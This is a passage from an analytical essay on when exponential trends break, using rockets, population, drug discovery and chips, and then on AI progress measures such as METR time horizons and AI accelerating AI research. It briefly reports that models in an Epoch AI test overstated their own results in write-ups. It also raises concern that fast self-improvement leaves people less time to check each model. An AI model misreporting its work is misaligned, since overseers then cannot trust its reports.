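where Δv is the speed it gains and u is the speed of its exhaust, about 4.4 kilometres a second for the best chemical rockets. A gain of 9 kilometres a second requires a ratio of about 8. Twice the gain requires a ratio of 60, and three times the gain requires one of 460. Each equal step in speed multiplies the fuel, so exponential growth in speed soon needs an impossible amount of it.

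Demand for higher speeds also ran out. After astronauts reached the Moon, no reachable destination required a much faster ship, and the American government cut its spending on space. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976. Concorde, which carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, stopped flying in 2003. Engineers could build a faster airliner, but too few passengers would pay the fare.

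### World population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a forecast in Science under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve reaches infinity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. The estimates typically lay within about 7 per cent of it.

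Von Foerster and his students also had a theory of why human population growth might speed up. In most species crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. But humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might solve its problems better and grow at a faster percentage rate. In the earlier feedback equation, this means φ is about 2. The theory is much like Kurzweil's theory of self-improvement, but with stronger feedback. They expected technology to keep up with the need for food, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

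The next table compares the formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The 2026 figure is the United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The forecast date passed three weeks ago, when the population was growing by 0.83 per cent a year.

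For more than thirty years the population forecast looked good, and even slightly low. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the population fell behind the forecast in about 1993, but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* puts it still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. Textbooks cited the equation into the 1980s, usually without questioning it.

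But the growth rate had peaked in 1963, at over 2 per cent a year, three years after the forecast appeared (Ortiz-Ospina 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*). To stay on the hyperbola, the rate had to keep rising, to 2.9 per cent by 1993, but by then it had fallen to about 1.5 per cent. The population had started out above the curve, so the slower growth took decades to show up in the total. Anyone comparing the total with the forecast got no warning until 1993, though the problem was visible in the growth rate by the mid-1970s.

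The trend broke because people chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and his students had recommended a mechanism to hold the population steady, which they calculated would have to cut the birth rate by about half. No such global mechanism caused the fall, although some governments did press people to have smaller families. The demographer Peter McDonald, quoted in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), says that fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

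### The supply of scientists

Some growth has to end because it uses up something that grows more slowly. The historian Derek de Solla Price made this argument about science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He estimated that science had grown 100,000-fold since the seventeenth century, doubling about every 15 years. Another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". At the same pace, that increase would take 6.6 doublings, or about a century.

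Price's argument requires no theory of how science grows. A forecaster extends the trends in the number of scientists and the population until scientists would outnumber people. The trend in scientists must break by that date and could break much earlier.

So far it has come later than Price's readers might have expected. Bloom and colleagues estimate that effective research in the United States doubled about every 15 or 16 years between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Growth evidently continued for decades after Price's warning, although effective research isn't quite a count of scientists.

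The ceiling matters for computer chips because chip progress has relied on growing research effort. On Bloom and colleagues' main figures, β for chips is about 0.19. If research effort could grow only as fast as the world's population does now, the effort equation gives long-run progress of 0.83/0.19, or about 4.4 per cent a year. The number of transistors on a chip would then double every 16 years instead of every two. But Price's limit applies to people, so machines that could do research would raise it.

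### Drug discovery

Drug companies use information technology heavily, but for decades their research spending produced fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar. Scannell and colleagues, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), counted the new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about 7 per cent a year. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards.

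The tools had improved greatly over the same period. DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Chemists could make several hundred times as many candidate molecules a year, and the cost of testing a molecule against a protein had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. If better information tools were enough to speed up a field, drug discovery should have been one of the first to benefit.

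Scannell and colleagues suggested several reasons for the decline. A new drug has to be better than all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators tighten the rules after a drug does harm and seldom relax them. Companies also spent freely while profits were high. Finally, companies came to rely on screening vast numbers of molecules against single proteins, and this explanation bears most directly on Kurzweil's argument. If a test poorly predicts what will work in patients, running it a thousand times more often mostly produces more failures.

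The philosopher Nordmann (2008) makes a similar point about diagnosis in *Singular Simplicity*. Some enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform medicine because a "lab on a chip" can take many more measurements from one drop of blood. Nordmann replies that doctors already have more measurements than they can use, and that they will need advances in pathology and physiology to make sense of the rest.

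Extending Eroom's law, another exponential trend, would also have been a mistake. By Bloom and colleagues' count, the number of new drugs per unit of research effort roughly doubled between 2007 and 2014. If it had kept halving every nine years, it would have fallen by about 40 per cent.

### Why trends break

Jaron Lanier sorted some older failures in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000). In his examples the trends were real, but something interrupted them, they outran their own logic, they ran out of world to expand into, or other processes consumed them. The trends above suggest a slightly different list:

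| Cause | Main examples | Sign to look for | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit on the measured quantity | Clock speed, memory cells | Rising heat, fuel or manufacturing difficulty with each step | The measure stalls, though a related one may keep growing |
| An exhausted input | Scientists as a share of the population | An input that grows faster than its source | Growth falls towards that of the source |
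| A change in what people want | World population, airliner speed | A falling growth rate, or buyers who won't pay for more | Growth fades, even with no physical obstacle |
| A shock | Disk factories in 2011, storage prices in 2026 | Usually none | A jump in level, after which the old rate may or may not return |

These causes often occur together. Rockets needed too much fuel just as governments lost interest in going faster. Disk makers faced floods, the limits of small magnetic grains and a drop in the number of competitors, all within a few years. The rising cost of American coal plants also had more than one cause. Explaining a break by the most dramatic event near its date is therefore risky.

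Physical limits and exhausted inputs are the easiest causes of a break to foresee, because a forecaster can calculate them from something other than the trend. But the absolute limit is usually too distant to help predict when a trend will break. The top speed of human travel stopped rising after Apollo, far below the speed of light, and population growth slowed because people had fewer children, long before they ran out of space. A forecaster does better to ask what each further doubling requires and whether anyone will supply it.

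Kurzweil's distinction between information technologies and the rest explains little about these breaks. The trends in clock speed and memory broke for physical reasons, and the trend in disks broke partly because of a flood. None of these causes depends on whether the product handles information. Feedback did not prevent a break either, since von Foerster and his students put it at the centre of their model, and the model failed when people wanted smaller families. Information technology does seem to have had more ways to keep improving after a particular trend ended.

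### When another measure can rescue a trend

When clock speed stalled, chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Computation per dollar kept improving. HumanProgress' *vastly cheaper computation* gives the price of a gigaflop, a billion arithmetic operations a second. In 2018 dollars it fell from $46.4 million in 1984 to $956 in 2000, and it was about 3 cents in late 2017. The price halved about every 12 months in the first period and every 14 months in the second, so the end of growth in clock speed is barely visible. (These are prices for the cheapest suitable hardware, often graphics processors, so they flatter the record for ordinary computers.)

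The reason is easy to see from the parts of the measure:

computation per dollar = clock speed × operations per step × number of cores ÷ price

Clock speed is one of four terms, and the other three can compensate when it stops improving. The trend in a measure made of several parts is less likely to break than the trend in any single part, provided engineers can trade one part for another.

A measure that combines price and speed can still be wrong if it relies on a bad forecast of either one. Kurzweil's book also charts the cost of a transistor divided by its clock speed. According to his source note, *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, the chart takes its later clock speeds from the same roadmap. If those speeds are four times too high, the charted cost is four times too low, even if the transistor prices are forecast perfectly.

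Kurzweil had good grounds for preferring computation per dollar. He already preferred it in 2001, before clock speed stalled, so he didn't choose it simply because it was still rising. His forecast for the human brain had also used this measure from the start, so the stall was not evidence against it.

For other purposes the change hides a real loss. Several cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from using n cores when a share p of the work can run in parallel:

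speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/n)

If 95 per cent of a program can run in parallel, 64 cores make it about 15 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than 20 times faster. Graphics and neural network training split very well across many cores, so for them computation per dollar is a reasonable substitute. A program in which each step depends on the one before gains almost nothing from extra cores. Someone who forecast in 2000 how fast such a program would run could not defend the forecast by citing the low price of gigaflops.

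Choosing a new measure after a break also makes it too easy to find one that is still growing. When top travel speed levelled off, an enthusiast could have switched to the number of passengers, the number of satellites or the speed of messages. Some of those trends are interesting, but none shows that people could travel faster.

A trend can continue and still be the wrong basis for a forecast. Lanier recalls that in 1966 Time magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would do so much that no American would need to work for a living. Productivity kept growing exponentially, as the forecast assumed, but people went on working, because output per hour does not determine how many hours people work or who receives the income.

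## What measurements of AI show

AI fits Kurzweil's explanation better than any other technology he has applied his law to. It is an information technology by any definition, and AI models now do some of the work of designing and training their successors. If this kind of feedback produces exponential growth anywhere, it should do so in AI. But few records go back more than seven years, and models keep improving beyond what the tests can measure.

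### Time horizons

The best-known record comes from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models usually finish several times faster than people do.

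METR pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent horizon and s measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/s). In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. That makes s about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have about a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

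METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean even odds on every two-hour task.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. The first five rows below come from METR (2026) and the last from a later research note.

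| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The doubling time now depends heavily on where the fit begins. In the January data, it is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Over three years, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 50, 330 and 5,100.

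In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because there were too few tasks long enough to test the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

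### How reliable the horizons are

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. People completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. According to a METR research note (2026), one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. Correcting for such errors might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent.

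The choice of tasks matters even more. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public. If METR counted all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the formula would reduce the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record would be better. This is because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length.

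Most of these problems have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a log plot but doesn't change its slope, which sets the doubling time. The doubling time would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this kind of error.

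There is also some doubt about whether each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard each task is for AI from which of 26 models solved it. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

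The best models crossed that flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was. The flat stretch can't explain the later rise, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes. The twelvefold increase from that model to Claude Opus 4.6 took a year, a doubling about every 102 days.

The rate also depends on whether the model is allowed to write out its reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that have to answer without doing so. These horizons double every 373 days, about half as fast, though on a broader mix of tasks.

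### Exponential, faster than exponential or an S-curve

METR prefers a plain exponential, which fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It has not adopted a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because early data can't show where a ceiling would be, though such data can't rule one out either.

The case for faster growth rests on an increase in the rate of progress in 2024. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Epoch also finds that growth in METR's series sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Neither result shows that growth is hyperbolic, because two straight lines with a break between them would fit too, as Nagy and colleagues found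 for older information technologies.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, did assume a rising growth rate, so its forecast provides a rough test of that assumption. A reply in tdo's thread noted that the scenario's curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes in August. The reply's writer did not see how any model could close an eightfold gap that year, and took GPT-5 as strong evidence against the curve. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted.

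*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a more radical argument, using the steepness s instead of the horizon itself. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so if a model's success rate falls no faster than theirs, there may be no task length at which they overtake it. A horizon defined by comparison with people would then be infinite. The steepness estimates are noisy, and the trend across companies was not statistically significant before Claude Opus 4.5. An infinite horizon would mean that human working time was no longer a useful unit, and the model could still fail at many tasks.

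The argument for an S-curve is based on what companies have been spending. Epoch notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A company can multiply its computing for reinforcement learning very quickly while that is a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this shift caused the acceleration, the trend should slow towards its earlier rate. It had not visibly slowed by November 2026.

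Naam objects instead that the benchmark trend is weak evidence about real work. Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extending METR's trend gives figures 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts require.

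OpenAI's own numbers allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's update from November, gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The other two rows come from drawing METR's curve through those rates.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
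| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50 per cent horizon doubled in about five months, within the range of METR's estimates. The 80 per cent horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. Agents got much better at long tasks without getting much more reliable on short ones, so Naam and METR could both be right about growth. Two success rates are very little data for fitting a curve, and 80 per cent lies far outside their range. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also warns that as the models improved, its staff may have given them different tasks. If those tasks were harder, the table understates progress.

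### Scores that stop at 100 per cent

A time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which cannot exceed 100. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

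The score had doubled 4.3 times in 14 months, or once every 3.3 months. Another doubling at that rate would take it to 195 per cent by the end of 2026, but the score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Since everyone knows this ceiling in advance, a forecaster could fit a logistic curve instead. The ratio of solved to unsolved problems rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, and it can keep growing. But the curve would only predict how soon the last few mistakes disappear, not how good AI will become at mathematics, because the test has no harder problems for a better model to solve.

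Capped scores can also make fast progress look slow. *Understanding AI* follows the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 86.4 per cent, GPT-4o 88.7 per cent in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. A chart of the last three models would suggest that AI had nearly stopped improving. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) treats SWE-Bench, a test of programming, as finished for the same reason, now that Claude Mythos Preview has scored 93.9 per cent.

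Epoch's index avoids the cap on a single test's scores by linking many tests that overlap in difficulty. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so newer tests can extend the scale as models approach the maximum score on older ones. Anthropic uses the same method with its own internal tests added, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

The index has no natural zero, so percentage growth in it is meaningless. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change the percentages without changing the information. A forecaster can instead check whether models are gaining points faster, or convert the points into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, which converts to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130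 days. This is almost exactly METR's rate since 2023, but the rule came from models in METR's own chart, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

### Prices and algorithmic efficiency

The price of a fixed level of performance is closer to the measures used for other technologies. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving every three and a quarter months. In Farmer and Lafond's terms, this is a drift of about −2.6, three times that of DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest among their 53 technologies.

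The rates of decline behind this average vary enormously. In Epoch's example, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and one as low as 3.2-fold for a mathematics contest.

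Series that track the price of a fixed level of AI performance tend to begin unusually high, as the series for lithium batteries does. The first model to reach a given score is usually the largest and most expensive available, and cheaper ones soon match it. The price of last year's performance can fall fast while this year's best model remains expensive to run.

There is no sign that higher spending per task explains most of the growth in time horizons. Redwood Research tested this by excluding models whose running costs exceeded a set fraction of what a person would cost. The doubling time stayed at around three months, even with the strictest limit. Models may succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the costs look too low.

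Algorithmic efficiency is the counterpart for training. It rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimate that it rises about sixfold a year, which means that reaching the same capability takes about a sixth of the computing it took a year earlier.

Sources disagree about how much of AI's progress comes from efficiency and how much from more computing. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) calls the scaling of computing the key to AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons came from algorithms and the rest from computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress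 has dominated in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Kaplan has better data than outsiders, who have to guess how much computing went into each model. He says their guesses have typically been too high. If the guesses also became more inflated over time, outsiders would attribute to computing some progress that came from algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so a company with more computing may find better algorithms.

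### Evidence that AI is improving AI

By mid-August 2026, coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person, according to OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September. The agents' total working time had overtaken people's only in June. These figures measure activity, and OpenAI cautions that the pace of progress will probably increase more slowly. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks so that people can track the share that AI automates. That share would be more informative than hours, but it can't exceed 100%.

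The help varies widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running finished models. The agents have also contributed few of the ideas. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers who work on safety and the later stages of training credit people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Some who work on the earlier stages say they developed solutions jointly with an agent.

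The most striking figures come from Anthropic, by way of METR. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newspapers took three numbers from it, and each has a different source:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The slope of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, including unreleased models |
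| About 80% of the speed-up due to AI | METR's judgement, from evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted |
| Staff 12 times as productive | Informal polls on Slack and interviews with users of the best internal model |

The first is the firmest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it along with METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier rate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times. But this evidence depends on models that the public can't test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration was Anthropic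 catching up with its rivals.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He defends them by saying that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

The twelvefold productivity figure is the weakest of these measurements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found it to be of little use as evidence, partly because it was small and because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. Even if staff are 12 times as productive, most of the extra output has not turned into faster progress, since the rate of progress on the index has not quite doubled.

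OpenAI asked its researchers the better question of how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. If the remaining 60 per cent with agents are worth as much as the full team without them, each does the work of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, people without agents. That is far below 12, though it is still a guess about a trade that nobody had to make.

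AI has done worse in direct tests of its ability to do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

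AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies of agents working on open-ended research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results (Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). Two case studies are limited evidence, especially when new models arrive every few months, but they are consistent with what OpenAI's staff report, which is that agents speed up the engineering while people supply most of the ideas.

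### Separating feedback from money

AI companies have been spending more while their models improved. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of computing spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No industry can sustain that growth for long, so it matters how much of the models' progress depends on rising spending.

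Steady growth in spending can explain steady progress, but not an acceleration. METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster. Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, because companies spend money on experiments and staff as well as on training runs.

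Sales of better models pay for some of that spending, which makes it part of Kurzweil's second feedback loop. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This loop depends on customer demand and chip production, and it would weaken if either fell behind, however good the models were at research.

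The gain in algorithmic efficiency per researcher and per unit of experimental computing would help show whether progress comes from AI doing useful research or from higher spending. If AI is doing useful research, this ratio should rise with each generation of models. If spending is responsible, it should stay flat or fall, as it did for computer chips. A better test would be an experiment in which a company gives similar teams the same computing budget, supplies some with its newest agents and the others with year-old ones, and compares their efficiency gains after six months. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI also favour experiments, because they think the data behind the existing debate are weaker than most people realise.

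Current estimates are too imprecise to show whether AI progress would speed up or fade if AI took over the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that efficiency on fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research labour grows about 2.4-fold. If AI did the research and the amount of AI labour grew in proportion to efficiency, progress would speed up if the ratio of efficiency growth to labour growth, measured in logarithms, was above 1, and fade if it was below 1. The estimated ratio is 1.07, but the paper's margins of error allow anything from about 0.4 to 3.2.

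### Acceleration or bottlenecks

Those who expect acceleration think AI has already started to speed up its own development. Mowshowitz writes that naively extending METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent it. Forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Rodriguez describes the worry that if each model shortens the wait for the next, people get less time to check each one before it starts work on its successor. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early warning threshold.

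The opposing argument is a version of Amdahl's law. If coding is half of the work and agents make it instantaneous, research goes only twice as fast. OpenAI, which aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, likewise says that the tasks hardest to automate take up more and more of its own researchers' time, and that computing may limit progress more as other limits ease. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 0.83, low enough for the slowest-growing input to determine the rate of progress, as in Nordhaus's model.

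The most likely bottleneck is judgement. Companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. That month, Epoch AI gave six models samples of its own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees.

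METR did not find bottlenecks at Anthropic, which counts against this view, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too. None of the series above measures judgement, so it is hard to use them to forecast how long it will remain scarce. One OpenAI researcher told the company that they were better than the models at seeing which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would last.

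## Rules for extending trends and how well they have worked

Forecasters have published several rules about which trends to extend and how far. Some are supported by evidence from thousands of forecasts, and others only by a good argument.

### Kurzweil's rule and the chart that prompted it

Kurzweil allows a forecaster to extend a straight line on a log plot with an ordinary time axis if further methods exist to continue the growth and will not saturate. His best-known statement of this rule is his May 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, but he had already given it in September 2005, six months before The Economist counted razor blades, so he did not invent it in response to the razor example.

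The rule began as an answer to the blogger Kevin Drum. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's book but noticed that its chart of evolutionary milestones stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month, which implied that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

On that chart, which has two logarithmic axes, the gap between a milestone and the next one is a roughly fixed fraction of how long ago the milestone occurred. Drum's result was a gap of a week for a milestone a month before the present, so the fraction is about a quarter. The gap would then be 2,500 years for a milestone 10,000 years ago and 25 years for one 100 years ago.

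Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that a chart like this puts the singularity at "now" whenever someone draws it. If Benjamin Franklin, who in fact died in 1790, had drawn one in 1800, he would have found the singularity due that year. The arithmetic supports Kelly. The milestone 10,000 years before 2006 was 9,794 years before 1800, so the gap to the next milestone is 26 per cent of the time before Franklin's present instead of 25 per cent. Only milestones from the last thousand years or so would look out of line, and Franklin could have stopped his chart before them, much as Kurzweil stopped his.

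Kelly's argument is weaker when he extends it to ordinary exponentials. An exponential on ordinary graph paper does look almost vertical at its right-hand end, wherever the chart stops. But Kurzweil's forecasts about computers concern a fixed target, and the date for reaching it doesn't depend on when the chart is drawn. For example, if computing per dollar doubles every sixteen months and has to rise a thousandfold, it needs ten doublings, or about 13 years.

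Kurzweil agreed that nobody should extend the milestone chart, and said its only purpose was to show that evolution had sped up in the past. But his ban on extending charts with two logarithmic axes goes too far. The problem with extending the milestone chart is that it counts time backwards from the present. The power law for razors counts forwards from 1903, and its forecast for 2015 was not bad. Wright's law is also a straight line on two logarithmic axes, and it did as well as Moore's law in hindcasts.

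Kurzweil argued for his rule but did not test it. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts come close to testing the first half, because they project a constant percentage change, and the hindcasts' errors grew roughly as the theory predicted. The second half is harder to test because a forecaster has to judge at the time whether a new method will work. For example, clock speed seemed to pass in 2002 but stalled two years later.

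### Armstrong's principles

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School collected studies that compared forecasting methods on the same data. In *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* (2001), he uses them to compile a list of principles, and says which rest on studies and which on what he calls received wisdom.

His advice to use simple curves has good support. Of 32 studies that compared a simple smoothing method with a more complex one, 18 found no gain from complexity, nine found the simpler method more accurate, and only five favoured the complex one.

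Armstrong also warns against extending a change in the growth rate. He found eight studies in which forecasters had added a term for acceleration or deceleration. The term improved accuracy in one study and reduced it in five. Schnaars made almost 1,500 forecasts of yearly sales, and the models that included the square of time did especially badly. These results are evidence against the razor hyperbola and Kurzweil's double exponential. But Armstrong concedes that none of the eight studies covered cases where anyone had reason to expect acceleration.

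The evidence on how much history a forecaster needs is mixed. Armstrong calls it risky to extrapolate from fewer than five observations, but bases this mainly on received wisdom. Forecasts of the American population improved as forecasters used up to ten years of data, but more data than that helped little. Schnaars found no significant gain from longer histories.

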